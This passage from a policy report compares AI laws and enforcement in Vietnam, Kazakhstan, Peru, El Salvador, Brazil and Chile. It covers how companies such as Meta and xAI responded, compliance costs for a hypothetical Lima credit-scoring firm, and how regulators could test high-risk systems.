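Matching laws also do not guarantee that companies will behave the same way in each country. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a web-tracking study, tested 525 popular websites from several countries. Visits from Germany and Spain produced 50.5 per cent fewer connections to trackers than visits from outside the EU. Only 28 per cent of the sites showed cookie banners everywhere, and many showed them mainly to Europeans. The study calls this a "Brussels shield". AI providers that can vary their compliance by country could likewise offer fuller documentation and stronger safeguards in the EU than elsewhere.

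For AI law to spread the same way, the EU would probably have to offer countries with similar laws a benefit, such as accepting their regulators' assessments. It would also need to keep the AI Act stable enough to copy, and somebody would have to pay for drafting and training, as the EU did in Africa. Even with that help, six years passed between Senegal's data-protection law and the adoption of the Malabo Convention, and another nine before the convention entered into force.

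## Company behaviour and the cost of complying with several laws

When countries set different rules, a developer can sell one version everywhere, keep separate versions, delay release in the stricter country, stay out of that country, or lobby to change the law. Delayed release and lobbying are the best documented responses. No large developer is known to have left Peru, El Salvador, Kazakhstan or Vietnam because of an AI law, though many of the heavier duties in those laws did not yet apply at the end of 2026.

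### Late release and withdrawal

The clearest case in the Global South concerns data protection in Brazil. In July 2024 the country's data-protection authority (ANPD) suspended the part of Meta's new privacy policy that let the company train generative AI on Brazilians' personal data. Meta told Fortune (2024) that its method complied with Brazilian law and that the order would delay the benefits of AI for Brazilians. Later that month it switched off generative AI features already live in Brazil "while we engage with the ANPD", according to a statement quoted by Verdict. Brazil is a major market for Meta; Cyprus Mail's *Meta decides to suspend its generative AI tools in Brazil* (2024) notes that only India has more WhatsApp users.

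The order concerned training, so Meta seems to have withdrawn more than it had to. It may have been cautious, or may have wanted Brazilians to notice what they were missing. The authority lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to tell users more clearly how it used their data and how they could object. Meta's AI assistant launched in Brazil in October, a few months late.

Meta had also paused similar training in Europe but continued it in the United States, which has no national privacy law. Meta could leave one country's posts out of the data and still use a single model everywhere, although Siegmann and Anderljung thought that rules on training data might force a company to train two models.

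Fritz and Giardini, who run the Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, warn that firms may abandon whole markets if rules keep diverging. They cite Meta's delayed AI tools in the EU, Apple's decision to hold back its AI features there because of competition rules, and OpenAI's exit from China in 2024. Meta and Apple only delayed their launches, which went ahead in the EU in 2025. OpenAI had never officially offered its services in China, and relations between China and the United States explain its decision at least as well as Chinese AI rules do.

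Companies can also offer the same product on different terms in different countries. In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to give rival AI chatbots free access to WhatsApp, according to Público's *Bruselas obliga a Meta a dar acceso gratuito a WhatsApp* (2026). The order, a competition measure, does not oblige Meta to give a chatbot company in Lagos the same access to Nigerian users.

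There is less evidence of companies voluntarily applying one AI standard everywhere. The best-known example is from data protection, where Microsoft announced in 2018 that it would extend the main GDPR rights to its consumers worldwide. The AI industry has shown its preference for common standards most clearly in what it has asked governments to accept.

### What the industry asked of Vietnam

Large developers have mostly commented on Vietnam's law through their associations. In October 2025, the software association BSA asked the government to drop a requirement to store data in Vietnam and to allow more time for compliance (*Vietnam*, 2025). *AI ambitions test Vietnam's balance between innovation, state control* (Yoo and Dinh, 2025) reports that the October draft also required every foreign provider to have a legal representative in the country. MLex's *Vietnam removes data localization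 requirements in new draft AI law* (2025) reports that by late November, a new draft had dropped the storage rule and required a representative only for systems that need outside certification. The timing suggests that lobbying helped, but the National Assembly's debate on the bill a few days earlier may also have contributed.

Two days before the law took effect, CCIA (2026), whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, called for an 18-month moratorium. It warned that uncertainty "could deter market entry" but did not name any company that planned to stay away.

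The most detailed requests are in BSA's *U.S. Business Community Concerns Regarding Decree Guiding the Implementation of the Law* (2026), a letter sent to Vietnam's prime minister in May 2026. Four other business groups signed it, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the American Chamber of Commerce in Hanoi. The groups argued that companies might have to delay products that were ready to launch, and reminded Vietnam of its trade talks with the United States. Six weeks later the government issued its list of high-risk systems, translated in the Prime Minister of Vietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

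| Request in May 2026 | What the government did |
|---|---|
| 18 to 24 months from March 2026 for new systems to comply | Listed systems launched between mid-August 2026 and mid-February 2027 have until 1 March 2027 |
| No high-risk duties for general-purpose models without a high-risk use | The list describes particular uses and has no entry for general-purpose models as such |
| No high-risk duties for systems that only support a human decision | Many entries apply only if nobody reviews or approves the output |
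| No numerical thresholds | Some remain, such as airports with more than five million passengers a year |

The companies got part of what they wanted, although ministries were already drafting the list when the letter arrived and may have reached some of these positions on their own. Governments elsewhere have conceded more to industry. India told technology companies to seek official approval before launching new AI tools, then withdrew the requirement after industry objected, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025).

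In the letter, the associations also asked Vietnam to accept two international standards, ISO/IEC 42001 for managing AI within an organisation and C2PA for recording where digital content came from. If several countries accepted them, companies could reuse much of their compliance work. The associations also wanted whoever publishes AI-generated content to be responsible for labelling it, which would move the cost from the system's provider or deployer to the publisher. A small advertising agency in Hanoi, for example, would have to label the pictures it made with an American image generator.

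Kazakhstan's law has attracted much less public comment from foreign developers. AmCham Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Online Platforms and Mass Media Law Amendments* (2026), published two weeks after the AI law took effect, covers rules for online platforms and media. Local lawyers have been more critical. Khamidullina points out that the statute does not define AI developers, distributors or integrators, and does not clearly distinguish foreign suppliers such as OpenAI from the local companies that build on their models.

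### How EU rules reach African companies

A foreign AI law can affect a company that sells nothing abroad. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, examined how this might happen to banks, financial technology companies and other organisations in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. They read laws, guidance and company disclosures, and applied the same four business scenarios to each country. They chose the countries for their differences and do not present them as representative of Africa. They did no interviews and saw no confidential contracts, so the study shows how EU rules could reach these organisations but not how often they do.

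Okoro and Radeljić distinguish four kinds of exposure to the EU Act:

- **Legal.** The Act itself applies, for instance because a lender in Germany relies on a credit score produced in Lagos.
- **Contractual.** A customer or parent company demands test results, audits or notice of changes, whether or not the Act applies to the supplier.
- **Market access.** No rule or contract may yet require the evidence, but a company cannot win or keep European business without it.
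- **Supervisory or reputational.** Regulators, investors or customers ask questions even though the Act's reach is uncertain.

Legal exposure depends on details that many companies will not have recorded. The EU AI Act covers foreign systems whose output is "used" in the Union, but it does not say whether a risk score counts as used if it appears on a shared company dashboard in Paris and nobody there acts on it. The Act probably does not apply to a bank in Nairobi that buys a European system and uses it only on Kenyan customers, but the vendor may still pass on documents and restrictions it prepared for European customers.

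Contracts may place obligations on companies that the law does not impose on them directly. A company that labels training data for a European developer is not automatically a provider under the Act. But the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make written agreements with certain suppliers about the information and help the providers need, so the labelling company may have to show where its data came from. Okoro and Radeljić warn that European customers can also present their own preferences as legal requirements, and advise suppliers to negotiate.

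The paper's main finding is that the problem in these four countries is often fragmentation within each country rather than an absence of rules. A bank may assess privacy under one law, outsourcing under another and cybersecurity under a third, without any single process for deciding whether it is a provider under the EU Act. This differs from conflict between national laws, and a regional AI treaty would not necessarily fix this internal fragmentation. The paper recommends that African regulators map existing controls onto common tasks, such as keeping an inventory of AI systems, instead of copying the EU Act.

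The study's EU dates leave out the 2026 postponement. It dates most high-risk duties from August 2026, but those for credit assessment begin in December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The study's date for AI in regulated products is also a year too early. The Lagos company's high-risk duties therefore begin sixteen months later than August 2026, though its German customer may want the evidence sooner.

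### What the cost estimates measure

Most published cost estimates concern the EU, and many concern the GDPR. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking that the system complied. Together these costs equal about 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value. Companies using the system would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

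The Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that published Bhatti's paper, gave much higher figures the same year. It estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and that a business with a turnover of €10 million would pay up to €400,000 if it deployed a high-risk system. The Centre for European Policy Studies, which had worked on the Commission's estimate, objected that most of the €400,000 was the cost of setting up a quality-management system. Many companies already have one, and a single system can cover several products. Both estimates are based on the draft Act and on European companies, so they are of little use for estimating the costs to a start-up in Almaty or Hanoi.

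Bhatti argues that EU-style rules hold back innovation in the Global South. According to her figures, the GDPR reduced European companies' profits by an average of 8.1 per cent, and medium-sized companies each spent nearly $3 million on it in 2017 and 2018. She also cites a study that linked tighter restrictions on data flows to falls in gross output of 9.1 per cent in South Africa and 7.8 per cent in Indonesia between 2013 and 2018. Those falls cannot measure the cost of copying the GDPR, because it took effect only in 2018, most of South Africa's privacy law came into force in 2020, and Indonesia passed its law in 2022.

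Her think tank is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which receives money from large technology companies. Those companies have an interest in the conclusion, though that does not make the figures wrong.

The Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments, replies that regulation and innovation "go hand in hand" because businesses need to know the rules before they invest, and harm from badly designed systems can slow adoption. The institute has industry connections too, since its largest donor is the foundation of Larry Ellison, a co-founder of the software company Oracle. Its evidence is also indirect. The studies it cites show that countries with stronger contract enforcement and more efficient trade rules attract more foreign investment, but they do not show that AI laws have the same effect.

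The two sides disagree less about copying other countries' AI rules. Bhatti wants governments not to adopt the EU's rules wholesale, and the Tony Blair Institute says that governments cannot copy and paste rules from one country to another. Neither gives a cost for complying with Vietnam's, Kazakhstan's or Peru's law.

### A credit-scoring tool in four markets

Suppose a ten-person company in Lima sells a tool that scores loan applicants. Its customers are lenders in Spain, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Peru, and a credit officer at each lender makes an independent decision on every loan.

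The tool is high-risk in the EU and in Peru, where Osterling (2025) lists credit evaluation among the high-risk uses. Osterling's timetable places finance in the first group of private sectors that must comply in Peru, with a deadline of one year. DLA Piper's *Regulation governing the use of artificial intelligence in Peru* summarises the developer's duties as keeping records, ensuring human oversight, and having policies on security, privacy and transparency.

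In Vietnam, the tool stays off the high-risk list because the officer's approval is independent. The list's credit entry also covers only loans that reach a threshold set by the central bank. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) concludes that only listed systems carry the high-risk duties, so the company needs little more than a record of why its tool is not listed. Banks that buy the tool may need more help from the company later, because a central bank draft described in VietnamPlus' *Central bank moves to tighten AI use in banking* would require a person at the bank to review any AI-based decision that a customer complained about.

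The risk level is harder to determine in Kazakhstan, where a system's owner chooses it. Under the country's statute, a failure that causes users "material damage" points to medium risk. One post on Astana Hub, a site for the country's technology companies, also puts financial models at medium risk, but warns that a regulator could later disagree. Even at medium risk, the statute requires documentation, user support and a user agreement that people can read before using the system (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2025). Unicase's *Kazakhstan’s First Artificial Intelligence Law to Take Effect on 18 January 2026* also lists a yearly risk review and users' rights to an explanation and to refuse AI.

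| Duty | EU | Vietnam | Kazakhstan | Peru | Can one file cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Yes | Only if listed | Yes, reviewed yearly | Through security policies | Yes |
| Tests of data quality | Yes | Only if listed | In an optional audit | Not spelled out | Yes |
| Technical records | Yes | Only if listed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human oversight | Yes | Only if listed | Users may refuse AI | Yes | Mostly |
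| Notices and explanations | Yes, partly by the lender | Central bank draft | Yes | Yes | No, the wording differs |
| Conformity assessment | Self-assessment | Only if listed | No | No | No |
| Filing or local contact | Registration and a representative | Only if listed | No | No | No |

The hours below are invented, on the assumption that the company prepares the common file to the EU's standard and that the other regulators accept it.

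| Work | Hours (invented) |
|---|---|
| Common file: risk management (200), data tests (250), records and logs (200), oversight and instructions (100) | 750 |
| EU: conformity assessment, registration, representative, incident procedure | 220 |
| Vietnam: classification record | 20 |
| Kazakhstan: classification, user agreement, notices, explanations, translation | 90 |
| Peru: local policies and notices | 50 |
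| **Total** | **1,130** |

On these figures, the EU accounts for 970 hours, and the other three markets add only 160. This assumes that regulators accept the same tests. If Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Peru each required the company to repeat the 250 hours of data tests in a national format, the total would rise from 1,130 hours to 1,880. Some repetition would be worthwhile even if no law required it, because a model that predicts repayment well in Madrid may predict it poorly for farmers in Kazakhstan.

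Complying with Vietnam's law takes more work if a lender lets the tool approve large loans by itself. The tool would then be high-risk, and the company would need a dossier, a notification, a local contact point and a conformity assessment, which the list seems to let the company carry out itself. If this raised the Vietnamese work from 20 hours to 140, the total would be 1,250 hours. A lender could avoid the extra work by employing an officer who approves whatever the tool recommends. The law requires independent approval, but an inspector would have to show that the officer's approval was not independent.

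### Global firms and local start-ups

The same 1,130 hours would take up about 6 per cent of the ten-person company's working year, if each employee works 1,800 hours, but less than 0.1 per cent at a company with a thousand employees. This is the simplest reason to expect differences between national laws to favour large firms. Fritz and Giardini make the same argument after comparing 11 AI rulebooks, in which they coded 70 requirements. Rules with the same aim often differed in detail. After an accident, for example, a company may have to send several authorities different information by different deadlines while it is still trying to fix the problem. Fritz and Giardini did not measure what small firms spend.

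Fragmentation is a problem mainly for companies that operate in more than one country. If the Lima company sold its tool only in Peru, it would face one law and would not need the full European file. A global developer has to comply with every law but can spread the cost over many more customers. Small exporters are probably in the weakest position, because they have several laws to follow and few sales in each country. Under Vietnam's contact-point rule, for example, a company such as Google can use staff it already has in the region, while a start-up from Nairobi would have to find and pay someone.

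Counting compliance in hours also leaves out a problem that Arias Rivera raised about Colombia's bill: local companies often depend on a foreign supplier for test results. Okoro and Radeljić suggest that a bank unable to get this information should seek a better contract, restrict its use of the system or formally accept the remaining risk. A large bank can negotiate a better contract more easily than a start-up can. Kazakhstan's law makes the problem worse by leaving roles undefined, so a local company may not know whether it is responsible for a fault in the model it rents.

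Compliance can also create business, though not always for local firms. Bhatti reports that 17 Western companies and four Brazilian ones were selling privacy technology in Brazil in 2021. Foreign consultants and testers might likewise get most of the work in a country that adopts European-style AI rules. Shared resources could reduce dependence on them. Okoro and Radeljić propose that business associations write common questionnaires and model contracts, which would save each start-up from paying a lawyer to draft its own.

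### Do companies move to lenient countries?

People often argue that strict laws drive companies away. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* says that developers who find safety audits too burdensome "might move development" to places with fewer restrictions, but it gives no example of one that did. In Brazil, software and agribusiness groups warn that companies will train their models abroad if the AI bill makes them pay for copyrighted works, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn*. Creators reply that unless payment is enforceable, AI companies will profit from their work without paying for it. The bill has not become law, so the groups' warning has not been tested.

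Whether a company gains anything by moving depends on what the law regulates. Most duties in the EU Act apply to products sold or used in the EU, so a start-up that moves from Hanoi to Singapore still has to meet them when it sells a hiring tool in Germany. The Brazilian warning about companies moving is more plausible than the general claim, because a charge on training AI models is hard to collect from a company that trains them in another country. The Vietnamese law may also give foreign companies a reason not to open an office in Vietnam, since it is unclear whether the law covers services sold only over the internet.

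Bhatti's one statistic on actual moves is that nearly 30 per cent of Europe's "unicorns", private start-ups worth more than $1 billion, have relocated abroad. The figure comes from Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness and covers companies that moved between 2008 and 2021, before the AI Act existed. Many of them went to the United States for its larger supply of investment as well as its lighter rules. The figure is therefore not evidence that AI laws cause start-ups to move.

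The observed cases are mostly large companies delaying launches in large markets, and data-protection or competition rules explain these delays better than AI laws do. A small country might fare worse, because a developer loses less by staying out. The developer's absence would also be harder to notice, since companies rarely announce where they have decided not to launch.

Nobody seems to have published a survey asking developers whether Vietnam's, Kazakhstan's or Peru's law changed where they trained models, hired staff or launched products. There is also no comparable survey of what local start-ups spend on compliance, or of how often European customers put AI Act clauses in contracts with African suppliers. Okoro and Radeljić had to cite a British survey on the use of AI in finance, in which 75 per cent of firms said they already used it. Comparing when the same products were released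 in many countries, before and after each law, would test the relocation claim better than counting company registrations. El Salvador, for example, began offering technology companies a fifteen-year tax exemption two years before its AI law, so a rise in registrations there could be due to either.

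## Enforcement records and the capacity of regulators

By early December 2026, no authority in Peru, El Salvador, Kazakhstan or Vietnam appears to have announced a fine, a product withdrawal or a completed inspection under its AI law. So far, the four governments have issued rules and set up offices, and Vietnam has opened a register. The heaviest duties do not yet apply, which explains much of the lack of announced enforcement. Some lighter duties already apply, but not every authority can penalize companies that ignore them.

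### What the four authorities have done

Vietnam has done the most to set up enforcement. An implementation plan described by VOV gave ministries and localities tasks and deadlines. Decree 142 followed with the detailed rules. Digital Policy Alert's *Decree implementing Law on Artificial Intelligence including AI authority governance* records that the prime minister signed it on 30 April 2026, a day before it took effect, and that it divides oversight among several authorities. Le's (2026) *Vietnam’s New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control* reports that the Ministry of Science and Technology receives companies' notifications and that high-risk systems will face routine audits.

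The ministry opened an AI portal on 28 August. Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026) explains that companies can use it to declare risk levels, register systems, apply for sandbox trials and report serious incidents. The ministry also publishes violations there. By then the statute had been in force for almost six months, so a company that launched a medium-risk chatbot in April had a duty to notify the ministry even though the portal did not yet exist. The ministry does not appear to have published a count of registrations.

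Vietnam still has no penalties specific to the AI law. One offence in Decree 401, the upcoming sanctions decree for the digital technology industry, might apply to AI suppliers. It covers deliberately helping others commit illegal acts in the industry, for instance by supplying or renting out products, and carries a fine of 90 to 140 million dong (about US$3,500 to US$5,400), according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ.

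In November the government also signed Decree 415, on science and technology. The decree penalises breaches of sandbox rules, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Quy định về xử phạt vi phạm quy định trong cơ chế* (2026). If the decree covers AI trials, a company that volunteers for supervised testing could face a defined penalty sooner than one that never contacts the ministry.

Kazakhstan's AI law has applied since January 2026, and a companion law amended the penalties in existing legislation. In *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan*, Khamidullina and Greshnikov (2026) consider the fines minor for medium and large companies, and expect bad publicity to worry a bank or telecoms operator more. They also note that Kazakh courts have a well-developed body of rulings on personal-data breaches, and that companies often lose these cases, but that there is no comparable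 body of rulings on AI.

| Country | Main authority | In place by December 2026 | Known fines or inspections | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Ministry of Science and Technology | Decrees, high-risk list, portal | None | High-risk duties fall due in 2027; no AI-specific penalties |
| Kazakhstan | Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development | Statute and amended penalties | None | Law less than a year old |
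| Peru | Digital-government secretariat in the prime minister's office | Detailed regulation | None | Phased deadlines; no fines of its own |
| El Salvador | National AI agency | Agency and its first resolution | None | Few duties to enforce |

None of the four governments appears to have published a separate budget or headcount for AI supervision, so outsiders cannot tell how many qualified inspectors each authority has.

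A lack of cases is evidence of weak capacity only when a duty already applies, the authority can punish breaches, and breaches are visible. Kazakhstan will probably meet these conditions first, because its labelling rule is already in force and anyone can see an unlabelled synthetic video. If many such videos circulate during 2027 without a single case, the newness of the law will no longer be a good explanation. In Vietnam, it would be premature to infer weak capacity from a lack of cases about high-risk systems before September 2027, when the last deadline for existing systems passes. Peru might never meet the conditions under its present rules, because the secretariat has no power to fine and hiring more inspectors would not change that.

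### Independence from government

All four authorities belong to the executive, and they generally promote AI as well as supervise it. Vietnam's ministry is setting up the national AI fund, Kazakhstan's is responsible for a state AI platform, and El Salvador's agency exists mainly to support the industry. An inspector who reported a serious fault in a subsidised diagnostic tool would be criticising their own ministry's project.

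A bank has lawyers and can challenge a regulator in court, but a family that loses a welfare payment because of a government algorithm may depend on the regulator to act on its behalf against the state.

The power to decide what counts as high-risk also needs a check. Being on Colombia's proposed high-risk list would determine a company's duties, so Arias Rivera wants clear criteria in the statute and effective review of the science ministry's decisions. His argument applies at least as strongly to Vietnam, where the prime minister will update the criteria every year, according to an adviser quoted by Le.

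European governments have not settled this question either. Spain created an AI agency whose governing council has only one member without ties to a ministry. Italy's data-protection authority asked to supervise AI and stressed its independence, but the government chose its digital and cybersecurity agencies instead. These examples come from *The Rise of AI Authorities* (Saverino, Trigo Kramcsák and da Rosa Lazarotto, 2026), a University of Bologna Law Review study of whether Latin American countries are copying the EU's supervisory design.

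### The planned authorities in Brazil and Chile

The Bologna study compares legal texts, covering the EU Act, the choices of France, Italy and Spain, and the bills in Brazil and Chile. The Act leaves governments free to create an agency, give the work to an existing one, or set up a centre that combines general AI expertise with knowledge of particular sectors. A country that copies Europe could therefore choose any of these arrangements.

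Brazil's bill would create a National System of Regulation and Governance of Artificial Intelligence, which the data-protection authority (ANPD) would coordinate. Banking, health and other regulators would continue to oversee their own sectors, and the ANPD would cover the rest. The ANPD could audit systems, accredit private auditors, receive complaints, and set binding rules on impact assessments and incident reports. The competition authority, certifiers and self-regulatory bodies would also belong to the system.

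The ANPD had objected to an earlier plan for a separate AI regulator because their work would overlap. Saverino and colleagues see the new arrangement as a practical use of existing expertise, but worry that so many participants will issue conflicting decisions and make it unclear who is responsible.

Chile changed its design more sharply. A 2023 bill would have set up a national commission to authorise every AI system before anyone developed, sold or used it. This was far stricter than the EU Act, since even a spam filter would have needed permission. The government's 2024 bill replaced the commission with an advisory council and gave enforcement to a new data-protection agency, which was due to start work in October 2026. The study warns that the agency does not specialise in product safety or in assessing AI systems.

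Saverino and colleagues conclude that Latin American countries are adapting the European model selectively and are unlikely to copy its full supervisory structure. Their evidence supports this for Brazil and Chile, whose bills keep the European risk tiers and many of the regulator's functions. The bills assign those functions to data-protection authorities, whereas Spain and Italy chose other bodies.

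The study is less useful for judging whether these authorities will work, because a bill can list audit powers without funding any auditors. Its conclusion also describes Brazil as preferring soft law, which seems inconsistent with its own account of the ANPD's binding powers. Its table of national measures omits El Salvador's law.

The researchers discuss Peru only briefly. They suggest that its centralised model could suit countries with strong leadership on digital government. They also describe a pending bill that would let the secretariat in charge inspect and audit systems, keep a public register, hear complaints and prohibit systems that break the rules. The secretariat does not yet have all of these powers, which makes Peru's model harder to recommend.

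### How a regulator checks a high-risk system

If a Vietnamese bank let the Lima credit-scoring company's tool approve large loans without a credit officer, the tool would be on the high-risk list. To check it properly, the authority would have to complete a series of tasks, and failing at one could make the later ones impossible.

| Step | What the inspector does | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the system | Searches notifications, complaints and bank records | A register, and staff to look for systems that nobody registered |
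| 2. Check the risk level | Compares the provider's classification with how the bank uses the tool | Legal and banking knowledge |
| 3. Get the records | Demands the technical file, logs and test results | Legal powers and someone to contact at the foreign company |
| 4. Check the conformity assessment | Confirms that the right body used the right method | Technical standards and accredited assessors |
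| 5. Test the tool | Runs it on suitable cases and measures the errors | Access, local data and statisticians; sometimes a laboratory |
| 6. Visit the user | Watches whether staff review decisions and handle complaints | Inspectors on the ground |
| 7. Correct the fault | Orders a change, then tests the new version | Power to punish, and continued access |

The early steps of enforcement in Vietnam rely heavily on the honesty of providers, who are responsible for classifying their own systems accurately, according to index.vn. A company that wrongly declares its tool low-risk may never appear on the inspector's list. Complaints can expose some of these errors, but a rejected loan applicant, for example, often won't know that a machine made the decision.

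In Vietnam, a model needs classification only if it is part of a particular system. If the Lima company built its tool on a model rented from an American developer, the inspector could examine the tool but might struggle to see the model's training data. The company's contact point in Vietnam may not help with this, because the American developer only supplies a component and has not placed the scoring tool on the Vietnamese market.

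Testing is not always the most expensive step. Suppose the inspector wants to know whether the tool rejects reliable women more often than reliable men. The bank provides records of past borrowers who repaid their loans, and the inspector runs them through the tool. If the true rejection rates are 20 per cent for women and 15 per cent for men, the number of borrowers needed in each group is approximately:

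n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 900

With about 1,800 loan records, the inspector has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap, and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none. With only 100 borrowers in each group, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.4 percentage points, more than the gap itself. The test also requires a statistician and an ordinary computer, but no laboratory. The bank must hand over the records, and the Lima company must let the inspector use the tool.

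Transport dominates Vietnam's list. To check a system that controls trains, an inspector needs a simulator or a test track, and people who understand signalling. Vietnam's transport regulators are more likely to have these than a data-protection authority or a general AI office. This is a good reason to divide the work among ministries, despite the risk of inconsistent decisions.

Outside assessors can take over some of the testing, but somebody must first accredit them. If a country has no accredited assessors, its companies may have to hire foreign ones, who may not know the local language or have suitable test data. Kazakhstan needs less work from assessors because, as Khamidullina and Greshnikov describe it, the country requires audits only for high-risk systems classed as critical infrastructure. These systems must also pass security tests, which can show that a scoring tool is hard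 for an intruder to alter, but not that it treats women fairly.

### How Brazil regulates AI without an AI law

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, has acted on AI without waiting for Congress. In 2024 it made Meta suspend AI training on Brazilians' data, and it now runs a sandbox in which companies test AI systems under its supervision. According to TozziniFreire, the ANPD selected three companies for the sandbox. Metatext works on the security of autonomous agents, Synapse AI on railway management, and Prevvine on a medical system that doctors help to evaluate.

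The sandbox's first cycle began in March 2026, and the ANPD published a report in July. One finding was that the companies needed better communication with the University of São Paulo's AI centre, a partner in the project. Using a university is a sensible way for a regulator to get technical help without building a laboratory. But three willing companies are a small sample, and the sandbox cannot show how the ANPD would test the product of a company that refused to cooperate.

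In September 2025 the government also turned the ANPD into a regulatory agency and provided for 200 specialist posts, though these cover all of data protection, not only AI.

Sector regulators have gone further on particular uses. The medical council requires institutions that develop or buy AI to set up internal governance, and leaves the final decision on diagnosis and treatment to a doctor. In July 2026, the securities regulator created a financial technology division whose tasks include producing guidelines on advanced analytical systems. Unlike a new AI agency, these bodies already have staff and know their industries.

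This approach leaves gaps between sectors. A hospital must follow the medical council's rules, but no equivalent AI regulator covers an employer that screens job applicants by algorithm. The data-protection law may help an applicant get a review of an automated decision, but it doesn't require the employer to test the system before using it.

### Conflicting digital laws in Kazakhstan

Regulation is fragmented within Kazakhstan, as it is within the African countries that Okoro and Radeljić studied. Kazakhstan introduced its AI law alongside changes to personal-data law and a new Digital Code, which brings much of the country's digital legislation into one text. *Digital Compliance 2026*, by the law firm GRATA International, finds inconsistencies among these laws and gives online shopping as an example.

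A marketplace that uses AI to choose which products each visitor sees might class the system as low-autonomy because the customer decides whether to buy. GRATA International calls that a legal error. On its reading, someone acting for the system's owner must make the final choice, and no employee can approve a feed that changes within milliseconds. The system's function is to select and display products, and it does this by itself.

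The firm warns that marketplaces may wrongly believe they are safe from the law's bans on manipulation and hidden profiling. It sees the bans as aimed mainly at highly autonomous systems. Khamidullina and Greshnikov describe them as covering any AI system with the forbidden functions. If they are right, a manipulative feed is illegal whatever its autonomy level. The marketplace would still have to choose a level, and it could argue for the middle one if its staff can correct or cancel the recommendations. No court ruling has settled the matter, so two law firms can advise the same client differently.

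The AI law's permission to train on copyrighted works may conflict with the amended data law. Khamidullina and Greshnikov summarise the data law as prohibiting the untargeted collection of personal data from public sources to create or expand databases. A developer in Almaty who copies thousands of news articles might comply with the copyright rule and still break the data rule, because the articles contain people's names. Whether the data rule applies depends largely on whether a training set counts as a database.

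The data rule partly makes up for the AI law's lack of a ban on scraping for facial-recognition databases. Someone who compared only the two AI statutes would miss this protection.

Other duties are cumulative but don't conflict. The AI law requires a bank that uses AI to decide on loans to tell customers about the automated processing, and the data law requires it to get their explicit consent if the processing changes their legal rights. Consumer law now also requires sellers to explain the risks of products and services that contain AI. The bank needs someone to combine these duties into one process.

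The problem is easier to fix than it would be between countries, because Kazakhstan has one parliament and the ministry responsible for AI also oversees personal data. That ministry could publish joint guidance on recommendation systems and training data without negotiating with anyone abroad.

### Blocking Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

Governments can also act against an AI product even if they have no AI statute. Around the start of 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok on 10 January using its powers over online services, and Malaysia's communications regulator restricted access a day later under general communications law. The Malaysian regulator had first asked xAI and X, the social network that offers Grok, for safeguards, but found their answers inadequate because they relied mainly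 on users to report abuse.

Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X introduced or promised further safeguards. British, European and American authorities were also pressing the company at the time, so Malaysia and Indonesia were not solely responsible for the changes. In Brazil, the ANPD, federal prosecutors and the consumer-protection secretariat jointly told X to prevent such images but did not block the service. X also said it would block some kinds of image only where they were illegal.

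Indonesia and Malaysia acted within days, while Vietnam opened a portal only several months after its AI law took effect. For harm that is public and obviously illegal, an existing regulator with a quick remedy may be more useful than a new statute. However, a block also stops lawful uses, and people can often get around it with a virtual private network. It also does not give the regulator a right to see what tests the developer ran before release.

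An AI law is more useful before harm occurs. Jeff Nijsse, a lecturer at RMIT University in Hanoi, told Le that systems capable of making non-consensual explicit images violate Vietnam's list of prohibited acts and would need well-tested safeguards before entering the market. Indonesia and Malaysia intervened only after there were victims. An AI law is also more useful for hidden harms. A biased loan refusal is unlikely to appear on social media, so a regulator may find it only if the lender has a duty to test the system and keep the results.

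General laws can also give the state too much power. In December 2025, before the AI law took effect, a Vietnamese court sentenced the Berlin-based journalist Le Trung Khoa in absentia to 17 years in prison for posts against the government. According to Le, the indictment cited deepfakes of Communist Party and government leaders. The AI law does not remove this danger, because its prohibitions are broad and apply alongside the cybersecurity law.

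The next penalties for misuse of AI in Vietnam may well come under a decree on cybersecurity and personal data. Việt Nam News' *Using AI, deepfake technologies to create and spread fake news* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Public Security proposed stricter rules on deepfakes in a draft of the decree in May 2026. A country can thus have active enforcement against AI-generated speech and almost none against unsafe AI products. Counting both as "AI enforcement" would overstate how active its safety regulator is.

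### Sharing inspectors and laboratories

Small countries could share some of the work of checking AI systems. In a modest example from Latin America, the data-protection authorities of the Ibero-American Data Protection Network, which has its secretariat in Spain, began a coordinated action on ChatGPT in May 2023. They acted under existing data laws, without a treaty on AI. A company may find it harder to ignore a question from a dozen regulators than from one small one. Saverino and colleagues found no later official initiative showing what the network's earlier recommendations on AI had achieved.

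Testing AI models is the best candidate for sharing, because it requires rare skills that one country may need only a few times a year. Suppose that six countries each hire four testing specialists, 24 in total. A shared team of ten, plus one contact person in each country, would need only 16 people. These numbers are invented, but the saving is realistic whenever national teams would otherwise spend much of their time waiting for work. A shared team could also ask a foreign developer for access once on behalf of all six countries.

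Other steps are harder to move abroad. An inspector has to visit the bank, interview its staff in their own language and understand national lending law. The data also have to be local, so in the loan example, a shared laboratory could write the test and check the calculations, but Vietnamese officials would still have to obtain the 1,800 records.

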